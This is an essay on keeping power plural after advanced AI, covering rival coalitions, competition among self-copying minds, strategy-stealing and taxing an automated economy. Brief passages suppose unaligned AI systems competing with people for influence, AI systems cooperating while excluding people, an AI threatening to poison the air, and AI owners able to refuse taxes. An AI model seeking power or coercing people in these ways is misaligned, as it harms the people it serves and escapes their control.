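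Limits on computation can help cooperation too. People can't work out the consequences of every possible theft, so most follow a simple rule against stealing, which makes them easier to trust. An agent that could calculate exactly when it would get away with theft might not need the rule. Its potential victims could make similar calculations and protect themselves, unless the thief had far more computing power.

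### Agents that copy themselves or merge

Large organisations have long struggled to control their members. An emperor who conquers a distant province has to appoint a governor, who may keep the taxes or rebel. Problems like this have limited the size of empires and companies and left room for others.

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that AI could remove much of this limit. Copies of one system that all served the same person could run a much larger part of the economy than any company does now, without working against one another. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical AI chief executive that constantly makes specialised copies of itself and then absorbs what they learned, with almost no miscommunication.

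Such a firm's copies might all share a flaw that a rival could exploit, and copies that spent a long time apart could develop different goals. But the firm might dominate its competitors before either problem became serious.

The four rivals in the coalition example could use the same technology against the leader. If they merged, none of them could stay out of the fight or change sides. But the merged agent would have 60 per cent of the total and could dominate the old leader. Plurality would survive only if the members kept their own goals and could separate again.

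### Cheap attack and strong defence

The coalition example assumes that the stronger side wins. If an attacker instead needs three times the defender's strength, the leader can't beat even one rival at the start, because it has 40 and would need 45. At the same growth rates, it would take nearly 19 years, instead of five, to become strong enough to beat all four rivals together. After about a year and a half, however, it could beat a rival that fought alone.

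If attacking takes much less strength than defending, no agent is safe. Suppose one unit of strength used to attack can overcome three used to defend. A rival with 15 units can then defeat a leader with 40, and every agent has a reason to strike first. Alliances offer little protection because their members may not survive the first attack.

A defensive advantage is therefore one of the best protections for pluralism, but it also protects a leader from its rivals. If attackers need three times the defender's strength, the four rivals would need a combined strength of 120 to beat the leader. They have 60, so they couldn't use force to stop it from pulling ahead peacefully.

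Forethought suggests that a country with a temporary lead might make it permanent by reaching new resources first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and the leader might claim much of the rest. To prevent this, the other countries would have to agree on how to divide such resources before anyone could occupy them.

### Dangerous technology in many hands

Spreading power widely could also spread the means to cause a catastrophe, and the threat of retaliation won't deter someone who is willing to die. Suppose each person who knows how to make a deadly virus has a one in 1,000 chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance that someone releases it that year is about 0.5 per cent if five people know how to make it, and 63 per cent if 1,000 do.

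*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that people most worried about extreme misuse tend to accept more concentrated power, while those most worried about lock-in prefer to disperse it even if that brings some chaos. But a society can disperse some kinds of power without dispersing others. A thousand groups could each own robots and land and have a say in making laws without each having a virus laboratory. Better vaccines and air filters would also reduce the damage any one group could do.

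Agents could also inspect one another for dangerous weapons, so that no single inspector had power over everyone else. This works only while no agent is strong enough to refuse. In the coalition example, the four rivals could insist on inspecting the leader at first, but after five years the leader might be able to refuse.

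## Slack, or room to pursue goals beyond survival

Agents that can't dominate one another may still compete so hard that none has time or money for anything else. Slack is the resources and freedom an agent has left after doing what it must to survive or compete.

Zvi Mowshowitz introduced the idea of slack in 2017 and defined it as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. *Another look at slack* explains the word "binding" with an old joke about a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The law constrains the rich but doesn't bind them, because they have houses to sleep in. A poor person could gain slack if the town repealed the law or if they got a house.

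Removing a constraint can leave people with less slack. If a town repeals a law that closes shops on Sundays, every shopkeeper is free to open that day. Once a few do, the others may have to open too to keep their customers, and then none of them gets Sundays off.

Slack also differs from freedom. *Another look at slack* gives the example of a slave master who lets his slaves do as they please. The slaves may face few daily constraints, but they are still unfree because he could change his mind. People who lived comfortably on an oligarchy's gifts would likewise have slack that the oligarchy could take away.

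### Staying alive and keeping a share

An agent may need very little to survive and a great deal to keep its share of the world's wealth. Suppose two owners start with $1 million each and earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of its income, so its wealth grows by 8 per cent a year. After 100 years the spender is about 2,200 times richer, with $2.2 billion, but the saver has $13.8 billion. The spender's wealth as a fraction of the saver's is

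$$\left(\frac{1.08}{1.10}\right)^{100} \approx 0.16$$

The spender had plenty of slack for survival throughout, but an agent that spends anything at all loses share to a rival that spends nothing.

The loss is so large because the spender's budget rises with its wealth, from $20,000 in the first year to about $44 million a year a century later. An owner who only ever wanted $20,000 a year could set aside $200,000 to provide it and reinvest all the returns on the other $800,000. After 100 years this owner would have $11 billion, or 80 per cent of the saver's wealth, and would stay at that percentage. A fixed standard of living therefore reduces an owner's share once, while a standard of living that rises with the economy keeps reducing it.

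### Few or many agents, with or without slack

The number of agents that hold power doesn't determine how much slack they have.

| | With slack | Without slack |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents | A small elite with no serious rivals, free to spend on whatever it likes | Two superpowers that put everything they can into an arms race |
| Many agents | Thousands of communities with secure property and different ways of life | Billions of AI workers that earn just enough to keep running |

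Breaking up an elite could therefore replace a few agents that have slack with many that have none. But concentrating power doesn't guarantee slack, even for the people at the top. A dictator who depends on generals and officials has to spend heavily to keep them loyal, and may lose everything if a rival offers them more.

### What slack makes possible

In the Slate Star Codex essay *Studies On Slack* (2020), Scott Alexander imagines animals that need three mutations to evolve an eye. Each mutation adds a part that requires 1 per cent more food, and no part helps until the animal has all three. Under intense competition, animals with one part die out before their descendants can acquire the others. If competition is weaker, perhaps because a disaster has emptied the land, some lineages survive long enough to acquire all three. With no competition at all, eyes might appear but wouldn't spread,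 so an intermediate level of competition is best.

A company that wants to challenge a monopoly has a similar problem. Alexander's example is someone who could make better airliners than Boeing but would lose money for years while building the factory. Without large reserves, the challenger would go bankrupt before selling a plane. In an economy where most agents have no slack, the few that do may face no new competitors.

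An animal can't choose to compete less, because its rivals would replace it, but a group with enforceable rules can give its members slack. A university that reviews its researchers every year will tend to get fashionable papers that are soon forgotten, while one that offers tenure lets people spend years on a hard problem. If tenure leads to better research, universities that offer it should win more prestige, and others should copy them. But competition for prestige protects only the slack that helps a university win it, so the university has no competitive reason to fund a professor's unrelated interests, such as sailing.

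### How competition could remove slack

*Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz's reply to Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), summarises the essay as arguing that perfect competition destroys everything of value except whatever the competitors are competing for. Alexander imagines rats that arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until there is barely enough to eat. Rats that give up art to search for food then leave more descendants, and eventually the artists die out.

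Alexander gives four reasons why people haven't ended up like the rats. Resources have recently grown faster than the population. Bodies have limits, such as the need for sleep and nine months of pregnancy. Companies and politicians have to please workers, customers and voters. People can also agree on rules and enforce them.

Full automation could weaken the first three. AI systems don't sleep, and they could copy themselves until they had used up any spare resources. A coffee plantation with robot pickers would no longer need to offer wages and conditions that attract workers. Slack would then depend mostly on agreements.

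In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same reasoning to uploads, human minds running on computers. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, but an upload could copy itself almost instantly. If the economy doubled every year but the number of uploads doubled every month, average income would fall from $1 million to less than $500 in a year. A government that promised every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

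Bostrom describes two ways such a world could become worthless. In one, uploads outsource their arithmetic, writing and even personal decisions to more efficient specialised software, until no conscious minds remain. In the other, the workers are still conscious, but those that prosper do dull, repetitive work without a break.

The economist Robin Hanson describes a similar economy in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about "ems", or emulated human brains. Suppose it costs $5,000 a year to run an em and employers pay $8,000. Anyone who makes another copy can gain up to $3,000 a year, so people keep making copies until the wage is close to $5,000. *Behold the pale child escaping Moloch's mad maze* quotes Hanson's more general view that, without strong central controls, fast-growing groups will eventually push income per person down to near subsistence.

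Hanson doesn't think this future is necessarily bad. In Slate Star Codex Abridged, Alexander disagrees. He thinks it would be terrible if minds could also edit themselves and one another, because competition would then eliminate love, family, art and hobbies, none of which maximises output. An exact copy of a person may still love somebody while working long hours for low pay, so the dispute depends a good deal on how freely minds could change and how much they would gain by changing.

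Competition can remove all slack only if copying is cheap and open to anyone, the agents share no limits on how they compete, and growth is the only source of advantage. Each of these premises could fail.

### Workers, owners and imperfect competition

Cheap copying takes slack away from minds that live on wages and gives more of it to the owners of the computers they run on. An owner with $1 million and a return of 10 per cent can spend up to $100,000 a year without getting poorer. Fierce competition among firms removes extra profit, but it doesn't by itself stop capital from earning the ordinary return.

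Mowshowitz describes a more extreme case, in which every market is perfectly competitive. The ordinary return then falls to zero, and anyone who spends money on children or leisure uses up capital they can't replace. But perfect competition requires identical products, perfect information and free entry, among other things, and no real market fully meets those conditions. Farmers' markets are a common textbook example of perfect competition, but Mowshowitz considers even those highly imperfect.

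Alexander also argues that competition this extreme tends to undermine itself. People stop maintaining infrastructure and raising children, so their society has no reserves and the next crisis destroys it. Crises can therefore favour agents that keep some slack, but only if the crises come often enough. Alexander imagines a planet where a rare solar flare kills every animal without a shield, and a shield raises an animal's food needs by 1 per cent. If that means 1 per cent fewer offspring in each generation, and the two types start out equally common, unshielded animals outnumber shielded ones by about 23,000 to one after 1,000 generations, and the next flare kills nearly the whole population.

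Mowshowitz accepts that such shocks may stop in a technologically advanced world that has settled into a permanent state, so his argument is more reassuring about the next few decades than about the distant future.

### Secure property

If the law reliably protects property, an agent can fall behind others in wealth without losing what it has. The spender in the earlier example can enjoy its $2.2 billion no matter how rich the saver becomes.

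Without such protection, falling behind can be fatal. Suppose wealth buys military strength, and an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. The saver could then take everything from the spender after about 60 years. To survive, the spender would have to maintain its share of wealth, and it would lose most of its slack.

Bostrom doubts that property rights would be enough. Agents that care only about growth might eventually steal from the others, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. They could also claim resources in space that nobody owns yet. Even without theft, agents that value leisure might change their minds or have descendants who care only about growth. A million agents might also all want leisure and art to survive, but each would leave the others to pay for them.

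### Limits on copying and growth

A society could limit copying directly. Alexander points out in an essay for Astral Codex Ten that a UBI would require some limit on children, since one person could otherwise have a million of them and expect everyone else to pay. A milder rule would make anyone who creates a new mind give it enough capital to live on. If a mind costs $5,000 a year to run and capital earns 10 per cent, each copy would need $50,000. Copying could continue, but new minds would no longer have to live entirely by selling their work.

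Agents could also agree to limit how much they reinvest, and such agreements are much easier to enforce when growth is slow. Suppose 100 equal owners agree to spend a fifth of their income, and one secretly saves everything. At a return of 10 per cent, the cheat needs about 250 years to become as rich as the other 99 combined, which gives the others plenty of time to notice. If the cheat could instead double its wealth every month while the others' wealth stayed the same, it would need less than seven months.

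Bostrom thinks that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, could protect slack permanently. A country might tax agents that care only about growth and subsidise the rest, but it would then fall behind countries that did neither. It might foresee this and abandon the policy before falling behind. Alexander's universities avoid this problem only because tenure helps them compete.

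Bostrom uses "singleton" broadly, to include a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, but also a democratic world government, a stable alliance or a moral code that everyone enforces. A singleton therefore need not end plurality. An alliance could leave its members free to live in many different ways, provided that none of them could take control of it. Bostrom shows that some worldwide limit may be necessary if those who put growth first always outcompete the rest. He gives much less reason to believe that an alliance, rather than a dictator, would keep control of that limit.

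### Copying a rival's strategy

Agents might also keep their share by copying their most successful rivals. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers competition between people and "unaligned" AI systems, whose goals people don't share. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one and gain about as much. Mathematicians use a related argument to show that the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it and win.

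Christiano argues that if people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent, the people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. Each group could copy the AI's strategy and expect to do as well, so people would keep about 99 per cent on average. The argument is about flexible influence, which means resources such as money that are useful for many different goals. People could decide later what to do with them.

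Strategy stealing can protect an agent's share but not necessarily its slack. The spender could match the saver by reinvesting everything, but would have to give up whatever it was spending money on. Christiano expects that agents who care less about the long term would give their rivals a one-time advantage. That expectation fits the owner who set aside $200,000 and lived on $20,000 a year, but not an owner whose spending rises with its wealth.

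In a reply, Wei Dai objects that people may not understand an AI's strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI assistant that goes along with its user's mistakes will lose to one that doesn't. Christiano answers that users could ask their AI to gain flexible influence and make sure they stayed in control of it, without having to choose the strategy themselves. This requires AI systems that reliably do what their users want, and he worries that some people will hand resources to systems that don't.

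People also have needs that an AI lacks. An AI that doesn't breathe could threaten to poison the air, and people couldn't credibly make the same threat. Strategy stealing also doesn't help someone who starts with no capital.

### Cooperation and drift

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that competition destroys everything people care about, because competition produced human values. Kindness and friendship helped people cooperate, and groups that cooperated beat those that didn't. Even anger was useful, because it led people to punish cheats. Competition also hasn't made all life the same. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean with few distinct habitats, yet there are many species of them. When one species becomes common, other species tend to evolve ways to counter it.

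Millidge therefore thinks that competing AI systems might develop cooperative values similar to ours if they had roughly equal power and met the other conditions for cooperation. He expects much less from slack because he argues that organisms under weak selection mostly drift at random, and most changes make them worse.

One objection is that AI systems could cooperate with each other and leave people out, just as human cooperation hasn't done much for most other animals. Another is that an ally who cooperates only for gain will stop when it would gain more from betrayal, whereas a friend might not. Human evolution is also weak evidence about AI systems that can copy, merge or edit their minds, because human ancestors couldn't.

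The point about drift counts more against relying on slack for progress than against wanting slack. Alexander would partly agree, since the animals in his example need some competition for eyes to spread. But unlike mutating plankton, people with a free afternoon can choose what to do, and playing the piano can be worthwhile even if it never helps them compete.

### Whether a tiny share would be enough

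Bostrom distinguishes agents that die out from agents that survive with an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because others would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. The survivors might disagree. The galaxy has about 400 billion stars, and Alexander notes that there are only about 3,000 billionaires, or more than 130 million stars for each billionaire. Someone who owned one star would have a negligible share of the galaxy but far more energy than humanity uses today.

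A small share of total wealth buys much less of anything in fixed supply. Suppose the spender and the saver each own half of a 100-acre island, where land starts at $2,000 an acre, and each keeps a tenth of its wealth in land. After 100 years, the spender is 2,200 times richer, but land costs about $16 million an acre, so it can afford only 14 acres. Alexander expects the prices of authentic pre-AI objects to rise in the same way.

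Expensive land could threaten people's survival, though expensive beaches and antiques may not matter much. A tenant whose income stayed fixed while rents rose with the economy could become homeless during a boom. A basic income that rose with the price of land would help.

Computing power is easier to expand than land, at least until energy or materials run short. Alexander suggests that a UBI might buy enough computing power for people to live in whatever virtual world they liked. An agent's share would matter more if it used computing power against others, for example in trading, war or political persuasion. Uploads would be especially vulnerable to a shortage because they would need computing power as people need food.

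Status can't grow for everyone, since one person can rise in a ranking only if someone else falls. But people mostly compare themselves with those they know. Alexander imagines that the rich might live together on one planet and people with a UBI on others, so that hardly anyone would meet someone much richer. Each community could then have its own champions and celebrities. That wouldn't satisfy people who wanted to influence the wider world, because a tiny share of its wealth would give them very little say in how the rest was used.

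## Taxing an economy that runs on capital

Once machines do most of the work, a government might use taxes both to support people who no longer earn wages and to stop a few fortunes from outgrowing all the others. A tax can raise plenty of money for that support while doing little to limit the largest fortunes.

### Why wage taxes run out

Rich countries rely mainly on taxing wages, with taxes on consumption in a supporting role. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise. If $\lambda$ is the labour share and $\varepsilon$ measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls, the maximum revenue as a fraction of output is

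$$R_{max} = \frac{\lambda}{1+\varepsilon\lambda}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so that a 10 per cent cut in take-home pay makes people work about 5 per cent less. With a labour share of 65 per cent, a wage tax can raise up to 49 per cent of output. American governments collect about 25 per cent of output in taxes of all kinds. If the labour share fell below 29 per cent, no wage tax could raise that much, and even at 29 per cent the rate would have to be about 87 per cent. With a labour share of 5 per cent, a wage tax could raise just under 5 per cent of output at most.

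By then the economy may have grown so much that 5 per cent of output is more than today's whole budget. That would pay for roads and courts, but it wouldn't keep people without capital from falling far behind the owners.

### Consumption first, AI-owned capital later

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the machines produce, so the government should mainly tax consumption. Replacing all current American taxes would require a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent.

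They prefer this to taxing the ordinary return on capital because taxing the return discourages saving. Suppose an owner invests $100 at 10 per cent for 30 years and ends up with $1,745. If the government takes half of each year's return, the owner ends up with $432, a loss of three quarters, and so has a reason to spend early. A sales tax that doubles all prices halves what the money can buy whether the owner spends it now or in 30 years, so it gives no such reason.

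A constant tax on consumption works like a tax on wages and existing wealth. At a rate of 25 per cent, it takes a fifth of both, because $125 buys only $100 worth of goods. Without wages, it falls entirely on existing wealth. In the model, a government could set a very high consumption tax, share the revenue equally and give everyone nearly the same standard of living without slowing growth.

Real governments would have to stop well before that, because people would evade the tax or avoid it by doing more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government that can't raise the consumption tax any further should also tax income from capital, even though this discourages saving.

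In the second stage, most of the capital belongs to AI systems or to a few people who already have everything they want. These owners reinvest nearly all of the output or use it for their own projects, and consumers buy little of it. A consumption tax then raises very little, so the government has to tax the capital itself.

Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since whatever people take this year can't grow next year. If $\beta$ is the weight people give to satisfaction next year relative to this year, the best tax rate in their simplest model is

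$$\tau = 1-\beta$$

With a typical value of 0.96, people should take 4 per cent a year. The tax applies to the whole stock of capital, including that year's growth, not just the income from it.

Suppose the machines are worth $100 trillion and grow by 20 per cent a year before tax. A 4 per cent tax on the year-end stock gives people $4.8 trillion in the first year and lets the stock grow by about 15 per cent. A 10 per cent tax gives them $12 trillion but lets the stock grow by only 8 per cent. Within 15 years, the lower tax gives people more each year.

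The 4 per cent figure depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If it loses value faster than the simplest model assumes, people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to put off spending, and the best rate in this example is about 11 per cent.

The model assumes that a government can still collect taxes every year from an AI system that owns everything. I find this political assumption harder to accept than the economic ones, because a state that could do that would already have settled much of the question of who governs.

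### Eight tax bases compared

| Tax on | Who pays | What it discourages | How people avoid it | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Owners, when profits or dividends arrive | Saving and investing | Invest or report profits abroad | Slows the largest fortunes if they face higher rates |
| Wealth | Owners, whether or not they receive income | Saving and investing | Emigrate, hide assets or undervalue them | The most direct limit, if rates rise with wealth |
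| Inheritance | Heirs | Saving for heirs, but less than other capital taxes | Trusts and gifts | Acts once a generation |
| Consumption | Anyone who spends | Buying things instead of doing them at home | Untaxed sellers, or waiting to spend | Little at a flat rate |
| Land and natural resources | Landowners | Almost nothing | Dispute the valuation | Limits gains from land only |
| Robots | Firms that own them | Automation | Build elsewhere | Mostly raises money |
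| Computing power | Owners of chips and data centres | Building AI hardware | Build elsewhere, or use more efficient software | Mostly raises money |
| Tokens | AI developers and their customers | Using AI | Run a model privately, or under-report | Raises money |

A tax on capital income and a tax on wealth can have nearly the same effect. If a fortune earns 20 per cent a year, a 20 per cent tax on that income raises the same amount as a 4 per cent tax on the fortune. The wealth tax also covers assets that pay no income yet, such as shares in a start-up, but somebody has to decide what those shares are worth.

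Whether either tax limits concentration depends on its rates. In the earlier example of two fortunes growing at 20 and 15 per cent a year, a yearly wealth tax of about 4 per cent on the faster-growing one would stop the gap from widening. If both were taxed at that rate, the gap would widen as quickly as before, unless some of the revenue went to the poorer owner. A one-off tax does much less, since a fortune growing at 20 per cent a year can recover from a 5 per cent charge in under four months.

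California voters rejected a one-off tax like this in November 2026. Kaplow (2026), in *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*, describes it as a 5 per cent tax on most of a billionaire's wealth, including stakes in companies. Opponents said it would drive the wealthy out of the state. They outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*.

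Billionaires also put their own measure on the ballot, and it passed. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, call it a new obstacle to future wealth taxes. This fits Winters's claim that the rich have something close to a veto over policies that threaten their fortunes. But the same voters approved a tax on high incomes, so money didn't defeat every tax on the rich (LAist, *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*, 2026). A founder whose shares double in value may owe little income tax, though, until the founder sells some.

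An inheritance tax of 40 per cent every 30 years slows a fortune's growth about as much as a yearly wealth tax of 1.7 per cent. Trammell and Patel favour the inheritance tax because it should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. People tend to care less about what their heirs will spend than about their own future spending, and around half of what they leave is money they would have used if they had lived as long as they planned. But if medicine greatly postpones death, the tax will rarely fall due.

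Landowners can't respond to a tax by making less land or moving it abroad, but there isn't enough to tax. If an acre earns $1,000 a year, nobody will want to own it once the annual tax exceeds $1,000. Natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, so a tax on them couldn't raise more than that. Including city land would raise the limit, because land near other people earns more. Tax officials would also have to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system.

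Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument for taxing land to other sources of rent, including radio spectrum, satellite orbits, data that nobody can copy and monopoly profits. But a high profit may also be the reward for a risky investment, and taxing it away would discourage future investments of that kind.

Taxes on robots and computing power raise the cost of production at every stage. A bakery that owns robots would pay the tax, and so would the mill that sells it flour. Korinek and Lockwood would rather apply an ordinary sales tax to what robots do for households, such as cleaning. They accept that a robot tax could be useful early on by encouraging firms to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them. That benefit disappears once people's work has lost most of its value.

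A country could also make taxes on machines harder to avoid. Growiec and colleagues discuss taxing the electricity that machines use, which meters already measure. They also describe a plan in which governments cap the number of robots and chips and auction permits to build them. Companies would pay before the machines existed, which would leave less opportunity to hide them.

### Taxing tokens

AI developers usually charge by the token, a small unit of what a model reads or produces. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to prioritise studying a tax on these sales. At a rate of 10 per cent, a developer that sold $1 of tokens would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country. Businesses that use AI to make something else would be exempt, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, and so would small AI companies.

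The main advantage of taxing AI where it is sold is that customers are harder to move than data centres. A developer can run its models in a low-tax country, but its customers in Greece or Argentina stay where they are. Countries with no AI companies of their own could therefore collect some of the gains.

To collect the tax, a government would need developers to report their token counts honestly. Those counts are hard to check because the same text can break into different numbers of tokens, and some models produce reasoning that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check developers' reports against their own records. If that failed, officials could charge a standard amount for a typical use of each model, an idea they take from Norway. As a last resort, auditors could inspect how the model produced its answers. Researchers haven't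 yet made the first two methods reliable, so for now the government would have to use audits, the most intrusive of the three.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware could avoid these checks. This is a large loophole because the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would be a much bigger undertaking than a sales tax.

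They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations because software keeps getting more efficient. If a model learns to write the same website with half the computing, a tax on computing raises half as much, even though the AI replaces just as much human work. This argument works for a fixed charge per token. But they propose a percentage of the price, so if competition lowers the price as computing gets cheaper, the revenue from each website will fall too.

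Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax could at first reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. In the long run the token tax loses its tax base, because AI software's share of income falls towards zero under both partial and full automation.

That conclusion is a little too strong for the tax Irwin and colleagues propose. The price of a token has to cover chips and electricity as well as software, so the tax would still collect something from the owners of hardware. But businesses are exempt, so a factory could use AI to run thousands of robots without paying the tax. A token tax might usefully supplement a sales tax during the transition, but it couldn't support a whole population afterwards.

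### The case for a progressive global capital tax

Trammell and Patel argue that a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes, is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Without one, they expect the people who save most and earn the best returns to keep pulling ahead.

In a note added in January 2026, they discuss the alternative that Korinek and Lockwood favour, which is to tax all consumption at one rate and share the revenue equally. This tax is efficient because it gives nobody a reason to save less. But an owner who reinvests everything pays no tax while doing so, and in the long run a few owners would still hold all the capital, even if everyone else had a comfortable income.

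Concentrated ownership may itself be efficient, because large investors can spread the cost of good advice over more money. Trammell and Patel note that if efficiency were the only aim, the state might as well own all the capital and divide the income. They want many private owners mainly because ownership brings power. Spreading that power requires a person's expected lifetime tax bill to rise faster than their wealth.

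A consumption tax could also tax big spenders at a higher rate, but the rich might put off spending until a friendlier government lowered it. Trammell and Patel suggest that a government could instead require the rich to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year and confiscate any shortfall, which would amount to a 100 per cent tax on saving above a limit.

In Growiec and colleagues' comparison, no tax changes who owns the capital if the government pays out the revenue as cash. But they assume that everyone's capital grows at the same rate, so their model can't show what would happen if a progressive tax slowed the growth of the largest fortunes.

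### Who bears a capital tax

Albrecht objects that as long as wages matter, workers would end up paying much of a tax on capital. Suppose investors insist on earning 5 per cent after tax, and the government starts taking half of all capital income. Machines then have to earn 10 per cent before tax. Investors let the stock of machines shrink until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn that much. Each worker is left with less equipment and lower pay.

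In a simple model with an elasticity of substitution of 1, no depreciation and a capital share of one third, the tax eventually lowers wages by 29 per cent. Workers would be about 12 per cent worse off even if they received all the revenue. If capital's share were 60 per cent, wages would fall by 65 per cent.

A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because investors can save less instead of moving their money. Albrecht sees a tension in Trammell and Patel's argument, because they expect capital to multiply easily and go wherever returns are highest, but capital that responds so readily to returns will also shrink when a tax reduces them.

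The result depends on investors refusing to save for a return of less than 5 per cent. Billionaires who have nothing else they want to buy, or who want wealth for the power it brings, might keep saving at 3 per cent, and more of the tax would then fall on them. Albrecht treats the fixed threshold as a reasonable benchmark that could turn out to be wrong.

Once wages are a tiny part of income, a capital tax can't reduce them much, and its main drawback is slower growth. Trammell and Patel accept this drawback and expect it to be larger than it is today, because saving would drive growth when machines can build more machines. Albrecht's argument is therefore a good reason not to tax capital heavily during the transition, but a weaker one afterwards. If a government waits until then, however, the owners of capital may be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

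### How quickly capital could leave

Even a tax that investors would tolerate may fail if only one country imposes it. Suppose an investor has $100 million of capital in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but sends all new investment to the other country. If returns are $r$ a year and the investor reinvests all of them, the second country's capital after $t$ years, relative to the first country's, is

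$$2(1+r)^t - 1$$

Even if no machine crosses a border, the second country has twice as much after about eight years at a return of 5 per cent, or after seven months at a return of 100 per cent.

The example assumes that machines in the first country keep their value. If they instead lose 30 per cent of their value each year and the investor replaces them abroad, then even with a net return of 5 per cent, capital in the first country falls to $70 million after one year and capital in the second rises to $140 million. Rapid obsolescence would therefore make capital much more mobile, even in a slowly growing economy.

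Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove another obstacle to moving capital, since a factory without workers doesn't need to be near skilled people. Companies might even put machines in international waters or in space, outside any country's tax system. Governments that compete for capital would then have to keep their tax rates low.

Tax havens are easier to discipline today because most have small populations and therefore small economies. The United States pushed Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers. If a haven attracted most of the world's robots, it might soon be too rich or too well armed for anyone to threaten. AI could help governments detect cheating and keep their promises to punish it, but Trammell and Patel call this a tenuous hope.

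### Tax coordination in 2026

Governments are still far from a global capital tax. A United Nations committee is negotiating a convention on tax cooperation, with a session in Nairobi from 30 November to 10 December 2026. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes the convention as an umbrella agreement that would give developing countries more say over how governments tax multinationals, wealthy individuals and cross-border businesses. One protocol covers services sold across borders, including digital ones, and another tax disputes. The committee has three more sessions in 2027 before it submits the texts to the General Assembly that September.

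The work is roughly on schedule. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports that the leaders of the talks had published formal drafts of all three agreements by early September. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* adds that some countries want to require members to rewrite existing tax treaties to fit the convention. Otherwise, an older treaty between two countries might still stop one of them from using its new rights.

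Neither protocol would set a worldwide tax rate on capital. The one on services could matter more for AI because it concerns who may tax a digital service sold from abroad. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that unilaterally taxed its digital companies, and they expect similar pressure against token taxes.

They suggest that a group of countries with a large market, such as the European Union, could introduce a token tax together. The group could collect it from its own customers even if the United States and China stayed out. Taxing robots and data centres would be much harder, because their owners could build the next ones elsewhere and still sell to those customers.

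## Giving people income or giving them ownership

A government that taxes the owners of machines can send everyone cash or make everyone an owner. People might receive the same income either way, but different people would control the machines. Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control over capital each one gives to citizens.

| Scheme | What citizens get | Who controls the machines |
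|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | Private owners |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Regular cash payments | Private owners, within the law |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services | The state, through the shares it owns |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | Income-producing assets of their own | Citizens, if their shares carry votes |
| UBC with off switches | The same assets, and a way to stop the machines | Citizens, even if companies ignore their votes |

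Under a UBI, citizens can influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them, and a company may be able to escape those taxes and regulations by moving abroad. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, still receives its dividends and votes its shares wherever the company goes. UBC gives those rights to citizens directly, so no official has to pass the money on.

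In practice, this order doesn't always hold. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratically run fund with a large block of shares might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders could. A UBC scheme could also hand out shares without votes, which would give people income but very little say.

Universal basic services, such as free housing, food and health care, belong beside this list because they concern what people receive, not who owns the machines. The government could pay for them from taxes or a fund. Services protect people from rising prices better than a fixed payment does. If rent rises from $1,000 to $1,500 a month, a tenant living on a UBI of $2,000 a month has half as much left for everything else. Someone in free housing loses nothing, but officials decide where that person lives.

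The off switches are the most speculative proposal. Each citizen would own some equipment, with a device to redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. If 100 million people each controlled an equal share of a country's machines, one angry person could do little damage, but 30 million could stop almost a third of production. But some machines matter more than others, so someone who could switch off a hospital's power supply would have far more leverage than someone with a robot lawnmower. Trammell and Ho accept that the risks would be immense if a government did this badly, and they use the idea mainly to show how far citizens' control could go.

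### Equal incomes, unequal votes

Two people have incomes from capital of 100 and 10. If the government taxes both at a rate $\tau$ and shares the revenue equally, a person with income $x$ ends up with

$$(1-\tau)x + \tau\bar{x}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average income, here 55. With a tax of 40 per cent, the two people have 82 and 28. The government could instead move 40 per cent of each person's capital into a pool and give each of them half of the pool. Their incomes would again be 82 and 28.

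| | Incomes | Shares of the capital |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 100 and 10 | 91% and 9% |
| Tax and equal payments | 82 and 28 | 91% and 9% |
| Equal holdings of 40% of the capital | 82 and 28 | 75% and 25% |

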